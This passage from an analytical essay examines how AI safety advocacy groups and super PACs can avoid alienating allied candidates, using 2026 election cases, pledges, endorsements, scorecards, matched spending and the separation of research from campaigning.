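Signing leaves each candidate better off by 3, whatever the other does, so both sign. The group then has two allies on record without buying an ad.

But if the risk of an industry attack raises the total cost of signing to 5, refusing is better by 1 in both columns and nobody signs. In September, Common Dreams (2026) quoted a complaint that candidates were avoiding AI "for fear of unleashing attack ads" from industry super PACs. If that is right, a group may have to show that it will defend signers before many candidates will sign.

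The method also requires the group to hold back its help until candidates have answered. Public First's network started advertising in the same week that Axios described the questionnaire. One ad in Tennessee praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI and child safety bills, and others in Nebraska supported Pete Ricketts. Carson told CNBC that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, so few other candidates could expect a reward. There is no public sign that the questionnaire changed any candidate's position.

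In October, less than four weeks before the general election, Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The threat came too late to influence any primary. The same day, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in ads against three candidates (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). All three lost, but their defeats can't have taught other politicians much about the value of committing. Guardrails Alliance had targeted them because another super PAC, Leading the Future, supported them, and candidates can't stop a super PAC from spending on their behalf.

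A group can publicly ask politicians to reject a super PAC's support. In April, Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations, some of them AI safety groups, urged Democratic members of Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement (*Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026). The members they named included Jimmy Gomez, one of the three candidates Guardrails Alliance later targeted. A friendly politician can easily reassure the group by agreeing to such a request, and the group doesn't have to choose between candidates.

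### How much an answer is worth

About half of the possible 2028 Democratic presidential candidates whom reporters asked about AI didn't respond, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

Candidates who answer a group's questionnaire may not have written the answers themselves. Ala Stanford, a physician running for office for the first time, filled in a questionnaire from 5th Square, a Philadelphia PAC that promotes housing and public transit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of her responses ended with a chatbot's leftover question, "Want any adjustments?" An interview is harder to delegate, so a group choosing between two friendly candidates should probably hold one.

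Broad questions also get the same answer from nearly every candidate. Progressive Change Institute's *How Dems Ran 2026* counts 54 of 62 Democrats who won competitive races as supporters of reining in or regulating Big Tech and AI companies. The institute wants Democrats to campaign this way and counted only winners, but the figure suggests that asking whether to regulate AI would separate few Democrats. The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN, asks federal candidates to promise regular increases in cancer research funding and better access to care. Candidates from both parties can sign such a pledge, but a group can't tell from their signatures which of two signers would follow through.

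A group learns more from a more specific pledge, but fewer candidates sign it. The AI Pact, funded by a progressive PAC, consists of five promises, including mandatory safety reviews for AI models and the right to sue over harms the models cause. Its early signers were all Democrats except Dan Osborn, the independent who ran against Ricketts. Public First's Republican arm supported Ricketts, so signing didn't win Osborn the support of the safety movement's largest spender. Candidates have much less reason to sign a pledge if the groups with money don't support its signers.

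Answers can also go out of date quickly. Axios notes that most Democrats asked about a data center moratorium in late 2025 rejected it, but by August 2026 candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses. Politicians who changed their position to follow public opinion may do so again.

Groups can make candidates' questionnaire answers somewhat more binding by publishing them. End Citizens United (2024), which works to limit money in politics, warns candidates that it may release their answers. It doesn't require candidates to agree with every item, which gives them less reason to lie. A group choosing between friendly candidates could do the same and ask what each would sponsor in the first year. Even then, newcomers' campaign promises only weakly predict which bills they sponsor.

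### Calling several candidates acceptable

A dual endorsement is most useful when two friends face an opponent of the cause. In the earlier example, the friends have 33% and 29% of the vote, the opponent has 38%, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If the group endorses both friends and the voters it wins from the opponent split evenly between them, it has to move about 3.4% of the electorate for the stronger friend to win. If it endorses only the stronger friend and all those voters go there, it needs to move about 2.6%.

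A group that avoids choosing between two friendly candidates has to do about a third more persuasion, which may be worthwhile to keep both as friends. But it also gives up the votes that are easiest to move, those of people who support the weaker friendly candidate and already agree with the group on the issue. The problem mostly disappears under ranked-choice voting, where the group can ask supporters to rank both friendly candidates above the opponent.

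A dual endorsement gives voters little guidance when no candidate in the race opposes the group's position. When California's labor federation endorsed four Democrats for governor, one political scientist dismissed the endorsement as worthless.

Ratings can serve the same purpose as endorsements without being called endorsements. In August 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group, checked the campaign websites of the presidential tickets and of candidates in selected Senate races for its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024). The center rated candidates red if they didn't mention AI, yellow if they mentioned it without a specific proposal, and green if they had at least one. Any number of rivals could get a green rating, but so could a candidate whose only proposal was to repeal every AI rule, because the center graded whether candidates had a position, not whether it was good.

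The Center for Humane Technology (2026), which campaigns against harmful technology design, leaves the grading to voters. Its guide suggests five questions to ask a candidate and sorts possible replies into the same three colors. A candidate must understand the problem and offer workable solutions to get a green. The center also tells voters to consider which office the candidate is seeking, since a candidate for mayor may know little about federal rules.

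Most voters would probably have given both Bores and Lasher a green. A voter who cared only about AI would have learned that either was acceptable, which is roughly what Carson said in public. But the grades would give no credit for having written the law. A group could fix that with a higher grade for champions, like the NRA's A+, but then it would be telling voters which friendly candidate it prefers.

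### Praising one candidate without attacking the other

Supportive ads still hurt the rival, because a vote that praise wins for one candidate counts as much as a vote that an attack takes from the other. But supportive ads avoid insulting someone the group may have to work with. In the earlier example, pure praise leaves the break-even at 12 points, while an attack raises it to 30. Public First spent nothing against Lasher, but he still distanced himself from the group in his victory speech.

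A group can praise a champion of its issue who isn't in a contested race, so there is no rival to offend. Public First Action's $15 million project for Republicans opened with more than $7 million in ads featuring four members of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. One of them was Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who doesn't face voters again until 2030. Nobody was running against him, so the group lost no access by praising him, and other senators could see that it rewards people who take up the issue. But the ads didn't show whether the group would help a senator whose seat was in danger, which is what a legislator considering a risky bill most wants to know.

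A group that praises a politician also becomes associated with the rest of that politician's program. One of the two Blackburn bills that Public First advertised would write into law President Trump's call for a national AI framework. Trump made that call in an order targeting the state AI laws that Public First defends.

### Telling the rival first

Before announcing its choice, a group can call the candidate it isn't backing to explain the decision, promise not to run attack ads, and offer the same briefings and drafting help that its favorite gets. If lobbying is mostly free help for people who already agree, as Hall and Deardorff argue, the offer is valuable to a rival who cares about the issue. In the earlier example, lowering the access at risk from 2 to 1.5 lowers the break-even from 12 points to 9. The help may also make the rival a better ally, which would weaken the case for backing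 the favorite but leave the group better off whoever wins.

The closest case in 2026 was Carson's public praise of Lasher before the New York vote, but it doesn't seem to have helped much. Lasher could easily discount praise from someone spending millions to elect his opponent, and he had no sign that the group would treat him as a partner afterward. An offer of help probably works better if it comes early and from the policy staff, who can start helping before the election.

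The group also takes some risk by calling the rival, who can publicize the conversation or use the warning to raise money against the group's ads. Staff may discuss policy with both campaigns, but they can't discuss the group's ads with the campaign those ads support, because coordinated spending legally counts as a contribution.

### Waiting for the next round

Waiting gives a group more information. American Mission entered the Texas runoff only after Tom Sell had led the first round, and Sell won. Public First made its large gift to Wiener's side four months after the top-two primary, when it knew it was unlikely to offend the eventual winner.

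Waiting suits a group that mainly wants access. It can fail a group that wants to elect an unknown champion, who may not survive the first round without early money.

A group that waits for the general election in a safe seat can support the nominee without offending any friend, but the nominee will win anyway and owe it little. California's top-two system is an exception. When Guardrails Alliance began advertising against Gomez in October, he still had a serious opponent, the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. In most safe districts elsewhere, October would have been too late to affect who held the seat.

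### Defending a champion only when somebody attacks

A group could tell every candidate who supports its cause in advance that it will stay out of races between them unless an opponent of the cause spends against one of them. It would then spend up to as much as the opponent did to support whichever candidate was targeted.

Rather than choose between friends, a group can commit to helping any cosponsor who is attacked, whatever it thinks of the candidates. Under that rule, Public First would have owed Lasher the same help if Leading the Future had attacked him. A rival has less reason to feel rejected, and cosponsors elsewhere learn that the rule covers them too.

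Public First's spending for Bores began much like this. In February, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $450,000 supporting him after the industry's super PAC had spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). That was 41 cents for each dollar of attacks. The PAC's total stayed below the attacker's until the final week, but it finished at about $1.84 for each dollar of attacks, or $2.32 including its allies' spending. The first $8 million could be seen as a defense of Bores, but to Lasher the other $11 million was money spent to beat him.

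If spending escalates, a group that is defending one friendly candidate from attack can end up favoring that candidate over another friendly one. If an attacker opens with $1 million and each side keeps raising its total to 1.5 times the other's, the attacker will have spent $5.1 million and the defender $7.6 million after the defender's third response. The other friendly candidate, who attacked nobody, then faces a $7.6 million campaign for an opponent. A group that matches the attacker dollar for dollar stops spending as soon as the attacker does.

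Keeping to that limit is hard when a fight brings in donations, as the one in New York apparently did for Public First Action. Allies' spending also has to count toward the limit. By June 13, two other super PACs had reported spending about $3.6 million for Bores, which put his defenders together well ahead of Leading the Future, even though Public First's arm alone was still behind.

The group also has to decide which money it will match. The most workable rule seems to be counting only spending by known opponents of the cause, whether it supports or attacks a candidate. If the group counts only attack ads, the industry can avoid the rule by praising the rival. If it counts everything, it may match money that has nothing to do with its issue. For example, counting the Bloomberg-backed super PAC's money for Lasher would have justified $18 million for Bores. That is close to what his side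 spent, so the rule would have differed little from an ordinary campaign.

An opponent can also exploit the rule by spending a little to attack one friendly candidate so that the group spends against another. According to Curi, Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million, so a group with less money would need to cap its spending in each race.

The safest response may be to reduce the opposing group's funding. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pulled a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. The donation was about three times what the network spent against Bores, and withdrawing it hurt no friendly candidate. But few groups can influence their opponents' donors this way, and the withdrawal came three months too late to help Bores.

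### Keeping research apart from campaigning

A movement can divide the work between research charities, which can't legally take sides but can advise every candidate, and a separate political arm that chooses which candidates to support. Some AI groups already specialize. Gage, for example, describes Who Decides as a group that organizes people but doesn't spend on candidates.

Politicians may not see the division so clearly. In September 2026, FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, signed a letter asking Senate leaders for binding federal safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Carson co-founded, also signed. Its list of signers (ARI, 2026) includes Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose name is nearly identical to that of the research nonprofit. The letter was about legislation, so signing it broke no rules. But a senator's aide who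 knows Carson from Jobs and Democracy PAC could easily assume that all the signers belong to one movement with the same allies and opponents.

Political groups also have reasons to make the separation between research and campaigning less clear. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* lists AI safety researchers in the group's coalition, along with union members and parents, because the researchers' expertise makes the group's ads more credible. Donors also overlap. Gage reports that Anthropic researchers gave to Public First's PACs, and that Dream NYC's money came from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

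The public mostly hears about the donor. Anthropic's first gift went to an advocacy nonprofit, but Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Lasher also spoke of two AI companies instead of two networks. Legislative staff who meet these groups every week can probably tell them apart better than voters can, though nobody seems to have measured this.

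AI safety organizations have said little about their own neutrality. The Center for AI Policy said in its 2024 scorecard that it did not "approve or disapprove of any campaign's positions," but it also endorsed congressional candidates for that election, so the disclaimer covered only the scorecard. The Center for AI Safety endorses nobody in its newsletter, but Hiscott and Hendrycks described the 2026 midterms there as a success for advocates of AI regulation and credited Tomorrow Together with winning all six of its races. They added that AI's effect on the results was unclear, but a Republican whom Tomorrow Together helped defeat might still not read that as neutral.

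No large AI safety research group seems to have published a rule for dealing with politicians whom a political arm opposed. Such a rule could require the group to offer every officeholder the same briefings, bar its staff and board members from working for a PAC, and disclose major donors it shares with the political arm. These steps would make it easier to believe that the two organizations are separate. But the political arm would lose advice from the people best able to judge whether a candidate understands AI, and a small movement may not have enough experts and donors to staff and fund both organizations separately.
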